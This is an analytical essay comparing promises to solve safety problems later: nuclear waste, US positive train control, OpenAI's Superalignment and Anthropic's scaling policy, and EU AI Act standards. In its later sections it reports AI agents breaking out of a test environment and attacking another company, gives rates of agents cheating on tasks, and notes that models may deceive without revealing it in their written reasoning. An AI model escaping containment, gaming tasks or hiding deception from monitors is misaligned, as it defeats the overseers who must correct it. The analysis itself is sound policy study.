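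For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Stipulation Act would be a rule that before training or releasing a more capable model, a frontier developer must show how it will keep that model under control. This would avoid California's problem, because developers could do much of the work themselves. But it might well repeat Sweden's, with developers hurriedly writing impressive plans for officials who want to approve them. The Swedish engineers also had an easier task. The American regulator judged in 1984 that waste disposal needed "no fundamental breakthrough in science or technology", while alignment may need one.

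Operators have kept spent fuel in pools and casks for decades longer than they planned, and in 1990 the regulator did not dispute that casks could be safe for a century. Because the fuel could be stored this way, the broken promises were costly but tolerable. A developer that releases a misaligned system more capable than its overseers might have no comparable way to contain it while governments argue about what to do.

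## Why did automatic train braking take fifty years to reach US railways?

The US government missed its 1998 deadline for collecting spent nuclear fuel and still has no repository. Congress required American railways to install automatic braking by the end of 2015, and they also missed their deadline, but they finished five years later. The deadline ended a long wait, though that wait was less clearly a mistake than the delay over nuclear waste.

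### How the system works

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. The railway's central office sends a computer on the locomotive the speed limits and the stretch of track the train may use. Devices beside the track report the signals and the positions of the switches, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) describes the version that the large freight railways chose, in which the computer finds the train's position by satellite and continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver doesn't brake after a warning, the computer applies the brakes.

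PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering sections of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It does not stop trains from hitting people at road crossings or elsewhere on the track, which causes about 95% of rail deaths.

American trains often run on track that belongs to another company. PTC can brake a train on another company's track only if the two companies' equipment can communicate. One large freight railway had to work out which of 260 visiting railways needed the equipment, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015). Fitting PTC to one railway's trains doesn't stop another railway's train from passing a red signal and hitting them. Each railway's investment is therefore worth more if the others invest too, much as in the game where developers, researchers and governments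 each lose by moving alone.

### How long was the wait?

On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't require them. According to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), Darien was the first accident the Board investigated that train control technology would have prevented. In 1970 the Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" where passenger trains have to meet other trains.

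The fifty years are counted from the Darien collision, which the Board treats as the start of its campaign. A commentary in the trade magazine Railway Age objects that the Board had then asked for a study of automatic train control, which was not a recommendation for PTC. The objection has some merit. Railways had used simpler automatic brakes since the 1920s, but the equipment was expensive, and regulators let them abandon much of it as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War. The small computers and digital radios that made PTC practical arrived only in the mid-1980s. In 1987, after a collision that injured 153 people, the Board recommended that the regulator require a system to keep trains apart. The law was passed 21 years after that recommendation, and the system was finished 33 years after it.

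By the NTSB's final count, PTC could have prevented 154 of the accidents the Board had investigated. Those accidents killed 305 people, according to a Board member quoted in Trains magazine.

### Who waited for whom before the law?

In the 1980s the freight railways' associations drew up specifications for a common system, and one company, Burlington Northern, ran its own similar system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota. The trials went fairly well, but neither system spread, mainly because of cost.

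The regulator then tried to encourage PTC without requiring it. After a 1994 report to Congress, it committed about $40 million to prototypes. It later joined Amtrak (the national passenger railway), Union Pacific, the state of Illinois and the freight railways' association to design a single open system. That system did not prove viable, and the promised standards for making different systems work together "proved elusive", according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). The regulator doesn't explain why, so it is unclear whether the companies were holding out for their own designs, as members of standards committees often do.

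In 1997, after a crash in Maryland that killed eight commuters, the Board recommended requiring such a system wherever commuter and intercity passenger trains ran. The regulator replied that passenger railways could gain little unless the freight railways on the same lines invested too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), the regulator said the answer was "more affordable technology and commitments for joint action". In 2004 it told Congress, "we believe PTC will be more affordable in the future." This was a diffuse promise, because the regulator did not say who would bring the price down, how far it had to fall, by when, or what would happen if it stayed high.

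Each group involved was waiting for someone or something else. Passenger railways waited for freight railways. A commuter line through Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, had no automatic braking in 2008, reportedly in part because of the cost of equipping freight locomotives as well. Freight railways waited for a cheaper system, though their own prototypes did little to lower the expected cost, and the regulator waited for both kinds of railway. Suppliers probably saw little reason to develop parts that nobody had ordered, and many of the components did not exist when Congress acted.

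In 1998 the regulator ended the wait on one busy line by ordering every railway running between New Haven and Boston to fit its locomotives with the same system. Amtrak had finished installing it by 2002. Because the order covered all the companies, none had to worry about investing alone. But Amtrak, unlike most freight railways, also had a commercial use for the system, because it wanted to run trains there at up to 150 miles an hour.

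### Was it worth the money?

By the regulator's figures, the country would lose by installing PTC, whereas in a waiting game everyone would gain if the work got done. In 2010 it estimated that PTC would cost 13.2 billion dollars over 20 years and bring safety benefits of 674 million, or about 20 dollars of cost for every dollar of benefit. (These figures discount later years at 3%. At 7% the ratio is slightly worse.) The regulator valued a life at 6 million dollars. For the safety benefits alone to cover the cost, that value would have had to be about 165 million, assuming the value of preventing injuries rose in proportion.

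GAO did not trust the precision of these estimates, partly because they relied on data from 1999, but it agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits. Installation then turned out to cost more than the regulator had assumed. Its analysis allowed about 4.8 billion dollars for equipment and development, and the rest of its cost estimate was for maintenance. By 2015 the industry's associations expected installation to cost more than 12.5 billion dollars, even though the regulator had promised in 2004 that the technology would become more affordable.

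Railways had also become safer without PTC. Main-line collisions fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, according to government data that Trains reported. The regulator credited alcohol and drug rules, driver certification and better testing with substantially reducing risk. It also worried that an expensive mandate would make passenger railways cut services and push travellers into more dangerous forms of transport. Even after the law passed, 5 of the 13 commuter railways that GAO interviewed in 2015 said that work such as repairing bridges was more urgent than PTC.

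The calculation left out commercial benefits, such as saving fuel and fitting more trains onto a line. The regulator once projected that these could reach $4 billion a year, which would have reversed the result. But GAO found that the projection relied on a questionable study and assumed a more advanced system than the railways were installing. If the companies had believed in savings that large, they would have had little reason to wait for anyone else before installing automatic braking.

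Cost is therefore the better explanation of why nobody required PTC nationwide before 2008. It is a weaker explanation of why the railways still had no common standard after twenty years of trials. The regulator says that it, the railways and the Board generally considered the slow progress acceptable because of the expense. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements, which had included the technology since 1990.

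### A crash and a date

Congress was already considering a requirement for positive train control (PTC) before the decisive crash. In an earlier accident, in January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. A tank car leaked chlorine, and nine people died. In October 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring PTC, and the Senate passed its own version in August 2008.

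On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. The Board's chairman, Sumwalt (2018), told Congress that the Board had concluded PTC could have prevented the crash. The president signed the law 34 days after the crash. It required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous materials, and it gave railways until April 2010 to submit their plans.

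The law, and to some extent even the prospect of it, changed what the companies did. The four largest freight railways had already chosen the same basic technology from one supplier, Wabtec, and as the bill advanced they worked to make their versions compatible. By the end of 2012, railways had spent $2.8 billion but had installed only about a third of the trackside devices and fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives.

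Once the railways could no longer wait for one another to decide, they discovered what else they lacked. The table shows the situation in 2015, according to GAO.

| What was missing | Who had to supply it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Common technical standards | The large freight railways | 27 of 34 finished |
| Central office software | Two suppliers | Expected in 2014, still in final testing |
| Radio frequencies | Companies that already held licences | More than half of commuter railways lacked what they needed |
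| Approval for antenna poles | The Federal Communications Commission | Railways had submitted papers for about 40% of the poles |
| Safety certification | The Federal Railroad Administration | 13 technical staff, for plans that could exceed 5,000 pages |

The antenna problem surprised even the rail regulator. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, learned that freight railways had put up about 10,000 antenna poles without the required environmental and historical reviews, which include notifying Native American tribes. The commission asked the railways to stop building while it devised a faster procedure. Railways told GAO that they lost at least a year. The delay came from a missing approval rather than an attempt to save money, and nobody had noticed the problem because no railway had tried to build so many poles before.

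Small railways still had to wait for large ones. Of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed, 16 said their schedule depended, or might depend, on Amtrak or a large freight railway. One small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large one intervened. According to the Congressional Research Service, most small freight and commuter railways were relying on the largest railways to go first because developing their own systems was risky and expensive.

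The deadline also made some of the work more expensive. Railways began installing equipment on locomotives before the software was ready, so they had to take the locomotives out of service twice. One commuter railway told GAO that some of its costs for equipment and expertise had tripled.

### Moving the deadline

Attempts in Congress to postpone the deadline failed in 2012. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railways GAO examined expected to finish one to five years late, and 27 wanted an extension. The large freight railways warned of "crippling disruptions" if the deadline stayed, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. In October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. According to GAO, the regulator also had to grant up to two more years to any railway that had by then installed all its equipment, acquired its radio frequencies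 and submitted an acceptable schedule.

People died while railways were still installing PTC. In May 2015 an Amtrak train in Philadelphia entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve at 106 miles an hour and derailed, killing eight passengers. Amtrak had not yet switched on PTC there, and the original deadline was still seven months away. Two more fatal crashes, in December 2017 and February 2018, happened after that deadline on lines where installation was under way. *the ntsb is gravely concerned that* (2018), a reposted copy of Sumwalt's testimony, counts 22 preventable accidents and 29 deaths in the ten years after the law passed. Most railways could not have finished by the original deadline, so enforcing it might not have prevented these accidents unless the regulator had also stopped the trains.

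The extensions reduced the advantage of starting early. BNSF, the successor to Burlington Northern, had begun work on a forerunner of its system in 2003, and in 2013 it was the only one of the four largest freight railways that expected to meet the original deadline. One railway complained to GAO that extensions for some companies would unfairly penalise those that finished on time. New equipment can break down and hold up trains, so the first freight railway to switch it on could lose capacity while its rivals ran normally. Latecomers could also save money by building on approvals that larger companies had already obtained.

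BNSF could not finish on its own. In 2018 the regulator expected it to need more time because other railways using its lines would not be ready. Metrolink, the commuter railway in the Chatsworth crash, had promised to be the first of its kind to finish. In December 2018 it became the first passenger railway to do so, according to the trade magazine Mass Transit. Both railways got some of the safety benefits earlier than their competitors. GAO reported the fear of a disadvantage but did not measure any loss.

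In 2018 GAO still questioned whether the railways and the regulator were ready to finish by 2020. But on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. The work involved 41 railways and about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans.

A deadline that Congress could move thus achieved far more than encouragement had. It is less clear whether moving the deadline caused further delay. Several railways told GAO in 2015 that an extension would not change their plans because much technical work remained. But some feared that a general extension would let others slow down, and a company that had expected one since 2012 would have had less reason to hurry.

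The railways were also harder to punish because almost all of them were late. The regulator could have fined one late company 25,000 dollars for wilfully failing to finish a section of track, or issued an emergency order against it. But strict enforcement against almost the whole industry threatened to harm passengers and freight customers too. A government could face the same choice if all the frontier AI developers missed a safety deadline, especially if many businesses had come to depend on their models.

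When Congress postponed its deadline, it set a new date, whereas the nuclear regulator replaced its date with "when necessary". Congress also gave railways the last two years only if they had installed equipment that inspectors could count. In 2015 the rail regulator lacked the information to track each company's progress. The chairman of a committee of the U.S. Senate (2018) told a hearing that by autumn 2018 the regulator could identify nine commuter railways at risk of not qualifying. These conditions may have helped every railway meet the final deadline, but the companies also had five more years to get the technology working.

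## Have AI companies' promises to solve alignment later held back work now?

Many of the promises about AI come from the companies that build it, whereas governments and regulators made most of the promises about nuclear waste and train braking. The table covers five of the companies' promises, from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Promise | Who would act | What would count as done | By when | What would follow failure |
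|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: solve alignment for AI much smarter than people | A new team, with help from others | Evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community | July 2027 | Others could use the findings to plan |
| OpenAI, 2023: devote 20% of its existing computing power to the problem | OpenAI | Unclear, because nobody said how to count it | Over four years | Not stated |
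| OpenAI, 2025: build an AI research intern, then an AI researcher | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement | September 2026 and March 2028 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2023: have safeguards ready for the next level of danger | Anthropic | A detailed list of measures | Before its models reached that level | A pause in training or release |
| Anthropic, 2023: have safeguards ready for the levels after that | Anthropic | To be defined later | Before its models reached each level | A pause in training or release |

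All five promises name a company that would act, so none is as vague as "the field will solve alignment". But only Anthropic said what it would do if it fell short, and in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), said that OpenAI had no way to control an AI much smarter than people, and that such an AI could arrive within the decade. Existing methods depended on people being able to check a model's work. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, though it did not guarantee success.

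According to a footnote, a solution would have to convince "the machine learning and safety community". This left the judgment to people outside the company, which most such promises don't do. But these researchers have no procedure for deciding collectively whether they are convinced, and they disagree about much easier questions.

The promise of computing power looked firmer because it contained a number. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

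The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much by July 2027, and the promised amount would be 1.25% of the new total.

Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%, however the promise was interpreted. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more between budgets. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage of computing power held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

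The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its wider research. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune (2024) later listed eight more departures, including that of John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

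People inside the company disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff forced the board to take Altman back. Another said the team had been short from the start. The first account implies that the team lost its protector in a power struggle, and the second that the company had never given the promise much priority. Neither account suggests that OpenAI's leaders held back because they expected someone else to solve alignment.

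All of the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. That summer, OpenAI replied to a letter in which U.S. senators had asked whether it would honour the 20% commitment (U.S. Senate, 2024). It said that it would, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, which partly supports this account. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described making current products safer as separate, existing work. If ordinary product safety counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

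The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep its promise by using most of the promised computing power in the last few months. Outsiders could not verify that it had done so unless the company said how much computing power it had in July 2023 and what it counted as safety work.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that would focus much more on testing models under development. That shifted the emphasis from a problem that could wait to the immediate need to test those models.

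### Leaving the research to AI

The Superalignment team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. To make sure this first system was aligned, the team would use AI to help people judge answers that are hard to check. It would also search the system for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

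OpenAI kept a version of this plan after the team ended. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Harvey (2025) explained in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the researcher would handle entire projects on its own. These targets were for AI research in general, which includes making models more capable, and unlike the 2023 plan, they included no date for solving alignment.

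On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself.

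Some of those measurements reflect use more than ability. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day a human in its research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction, but it suggests that the agents often needed that direction.

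Even so, the promised technology appeared on time, unlike the British carbon capture plant and the American waste repository. But OpenAI had promised a tool that might help solve alignment, and it had not yet shown that the tool would. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that improves itself with little human help, and that nobody could assume progress in alignment would keep pace with capability.

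OpenAI said it was automating research partly in the hope of solving alignment. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. He also warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls OpenAI's reasoning circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

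A developer that hopes AI will solve alignment has to build more capable AI to find out whether it can, so the promise of a later fix is a reason to speed up the development that makes the fix necessary. The promise of carbon removal doesn't create the same incentive. A government that hopes to remove carbon dioxide later may burn more coal in the meantime, but burning coal doesn't help develop the equipment to remove it.

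The plan also requires some early alignment work, because nobody can rely on an AI's alignment research without a reason to trust the AI. It is unclear how much early work is needed, and a company that set a low bar for trust could leave a lot of alignment work to the AI.

### Anthropic's unwritten safeguards

Anthropic openly postponed some of its safeguards and gave reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed Anthropic's own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

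The policy described the level 3 safeguards in detail. For example, before Anthropic released a model, experts would have to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get dangerous help from it. The company would test its models each time their effective computing power grew fourfold, with a safety margin designed to cover sixfold growth. If it became able to build stronger models before its safeguards were ready, it would pause training or delay release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

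Anthropic offered only guesses for level 4. It compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it" and argued that safeguards written for distant systems would almost certainly become outdated. This was a reasonable defence of vagueness, because a company can easily commit itself to the wrong test. Anthropic also limited the vagueness by promising to define level 4 before reaching level 3.

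The meaning of "define" was less clear. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it would write the level 4 measures by then, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems. But the policy's list of commitments mentioned only evaluations, meaning tests of whether a model had reached level 4. Anthropic could therefore keep the commitment in the policy without writing the measures it had announced.

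That led to a dispute in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to a new model. Critics complained that it still had not publicly defined level 4. Someone at the company replied that the policy clearly specified the level 4 thresholds and that Anthropic had tested the model against them. The thresholds did exist, but Anthropic had not clearly defined the level 4 safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that it had left the higher levels "largely undefined". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the company never clearly defined the level 4 standards.

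Anthropic had also added an exception to its promise to pause. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from 2026.

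### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

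Anthropic had also counted on government help that did not come. Its higher levels called for protection that it thought one company probably couldn't provide alone, such as keeping its models safe from the best-equipped government hackers. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time its models reached those levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help. No government had agreed to do so, and there was no set consequence if they didn't. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that governments were acting slowly and that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

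An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This resembles the game in which any player who moves alone loses. Under the new policy, Anthropic lists the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and will adopt them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed that rule and none had a clear lead, none would have to adopt the safeguards.

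Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive measures. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

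Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of specific safety goals. The roadmap describes the company's plans in more detail than the old level 4 did, but the goals are not binding. Anthropic says only that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, which is a weaker consequence than the old policy set for not doing the work.

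Other companies also left their hardest safeguards until later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It did not specify what to do once a model could deceive people without revealing it in that reasoning, because researchers were still working on the problem. By September 2026, according to Kahn, Pachocki was warning that OpenAI could rely less and less on such monitoring, and that some models could complete complex tasks without writing down any reasoning.

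### Reaching a threshold

Anthropic's policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Until February 2026, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy removed that threshold and kept a more demanding one, which is reached when AI plays a substantial part in doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic no longer commits to giving such an explanation when it reaches the threshold, but recommends that the industry give one.

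On 10 November 2026, eight and a half months after the change, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, announced in a document for investors that it had reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three drafts of the document. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, a week later, it admitted that this had already occurred. In the third, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

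The policy allows this, because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. This is sensible, since the research behind a speed-up is over by the time it shows in test results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97 in the period that the company's August report covered. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers in both organisations thought it probably had not.

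Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for detailed records of its important AI development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. None of these steps requires the company to pause if it falls behind. Outsiders can't fully check the decision, because Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts, saying they could help its competitors.

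We can't say exactly what the 2023 policy would have required here, because Anthropic never finished defining level 4. One early guess at the definition was a model that would give a massive boost to a malicious AI development programme. Under a similar final definition, Anthropic might have had to pause until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic said openly that it had weakened a commitment, unlike the American nuclear regulator when it dropped its date for a repository.

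A pause would also cost more than it would have in 2023. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate, although revenue may well grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion on hand, so the company could probably survive a short pause. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Self-improving AI is therefore both a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy and a commercial goal.

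### Has safety work stalled?

Safety work can grow every year and still fall behind capability work. Suppose a company spends 10 million dollars on safety and 90 million on capability. If safety spending grows by half every year and capability spending triples, after three years the company spends about 34 million on safety and 2.4 billion on capability. Safety's share of the total has fallen from 10% to 1.4%.

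A falling share isn't necessarily a problem, because a good method may work on larger models with few extra resources. But it would be a problem if each new model brought difficulties that the old methods didn't cover.

Safety work has not stopped. Anthropic built the filters that its level 3 safeguards needed and has kept improving them. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that an older Claude model trained to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas almost entirely stopped misbehaving when tested on fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This is concrete progress on alignment, and it bears on the hard problem of getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

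Companies have also accepted some delay. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. In August it restricted work on one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, because of early signs that it had dangerous hacking abilities.

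The August restrictions slowed the model that worried OpenAI but hardly slowed the company's training work as a whole. According to OpenAI's own figures, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in the week after the restrictions. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

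In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating a lot when they try. But customers dislike cheating, so a waiting game was unlikely to delay this work. Gray Swan's rates also include only the cheating that its tests could detect.

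The evidence is less encouraging for systems that people can't check. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. But if alignment often fails to carry over between situations today, developers have little reason to assume that it will carry over to a system much more capable than its overseers.

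In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index. None got better than a D for its plans to keep very capable systems under control. The grades are reviewers' opinions of the companies' preparations and don't measure how much work the companies are doing.

Spending figures are hard to compare. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and said the money helped make it one of the largest dedicated funds of its kind. This single grant to outside researchers can't fairly be compared with Anthropic's far larger commitments for computing power, which cover many years and all of that company's work, including safety. Staff numbers can also mislead. The loss of a team of 25 may overstate the cut in safety work, because some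 of its members may have continued that work elsewhere in the company.

Overall, the evidence suggests that safety work has continued but falls short of what is needed. Developers are doing more to control their current models, but OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't think they have solved alignment well enough to keep developing AI at full speed.

### Did the promises cause the gap?

Anthropic's case is close to a controlled comparison, because the company made a detailed promise about level 3 and a vague one about level 4. It built the level 3 safeguards, and it says the policy pushed it to do so. When it changed the policy, it had still not written most of the level 4 safeguards. We would expect this pattern if vague promises delay work that detailed ones would prompt.

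But level 3 was also easier. Anthropic says it could put those safeguards in place alone at a reasonable cost, whereas some of the higher ones might be impossible without collective action. The old policy's level 4 security standard was fairly specific too. It corresponded to a published standard for protecting models from theft by governments, but Anthropic still moved it to the list of recommendations for the industry. So at least in that case, the problem seems to have been cost and competition more than vagueness.

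Superalignment is the best-documented case of a company giving safety less than it promised, but competition also explains this case better than the promise does. The team asked for computing power and its superiors refused, perhaps because they wanted it for products or other research. The promise could still have done some harm by reassuring outsiders who might otherwise have pressed OpenAI sooner. It could also have done some good, since without it OpenAI might never have assembled the team and the December 2023 experiments might not have happened.

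OpenAI's plan to automate research fits the hypothesis most closely, because the company openly hopes that a later technology will help solve alignment. Nobody can directly observe how many researchers and how much computing power OpenAI would have assigned to alignment without this hope. But if the share of staff and computing power going to long-term alignment fell whenever the automated researcher seemed closer, and recovered whenever it seemed further away, that would be fairly strong evidence that the hope has reduced current work.

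OpenAI believes the law should require companies to report how close they are to AI that improves itself. The company already counts its agents' workdays, so such reports could easily include the number spent on alignment, which it hasn't published.

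## Who is supposed to say what safe enough means?

Anthropic had hoped governments would help with its most demanding safeguards, but most governments that have acted on AI have left others to decide what a safe system must do. The European Union gave much of the job to expert committees, several American states left it to the developers, and the White House reportedly told the developers to agree among themselves first.

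### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or perform a safety function in a product. The duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, but the Act gives no figure. Lawmakers left such details to technical standards.

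According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by asking the European standards bodies for a standard. Experts from industry, universities and civil society write it while Commission officials observe. The Commission then checks the result against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard obeys the law, and it is up to them to prove otherwise.

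In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work on standards for the Act. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and robustness. Their deadline was August 2025, but in April of that year Euronews (2025) reported that they would not finish before 2026.

| | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Standards ready | August 2025 | End of 2026 |
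| Duties begin for standalone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies announced in October 2025. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

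On 10 July, about three weeks before the first duties were due to begin, none of the standards had been published. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that national members had approved the quality management standard. Four others, including the one on risk management, were in public consultation, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage.

That month the EU deferred the duties. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the "delayed availability of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the table. The final law has only the dates. Like the American railways' second deadline, they set when companies must be ready, even if the standards are late again.

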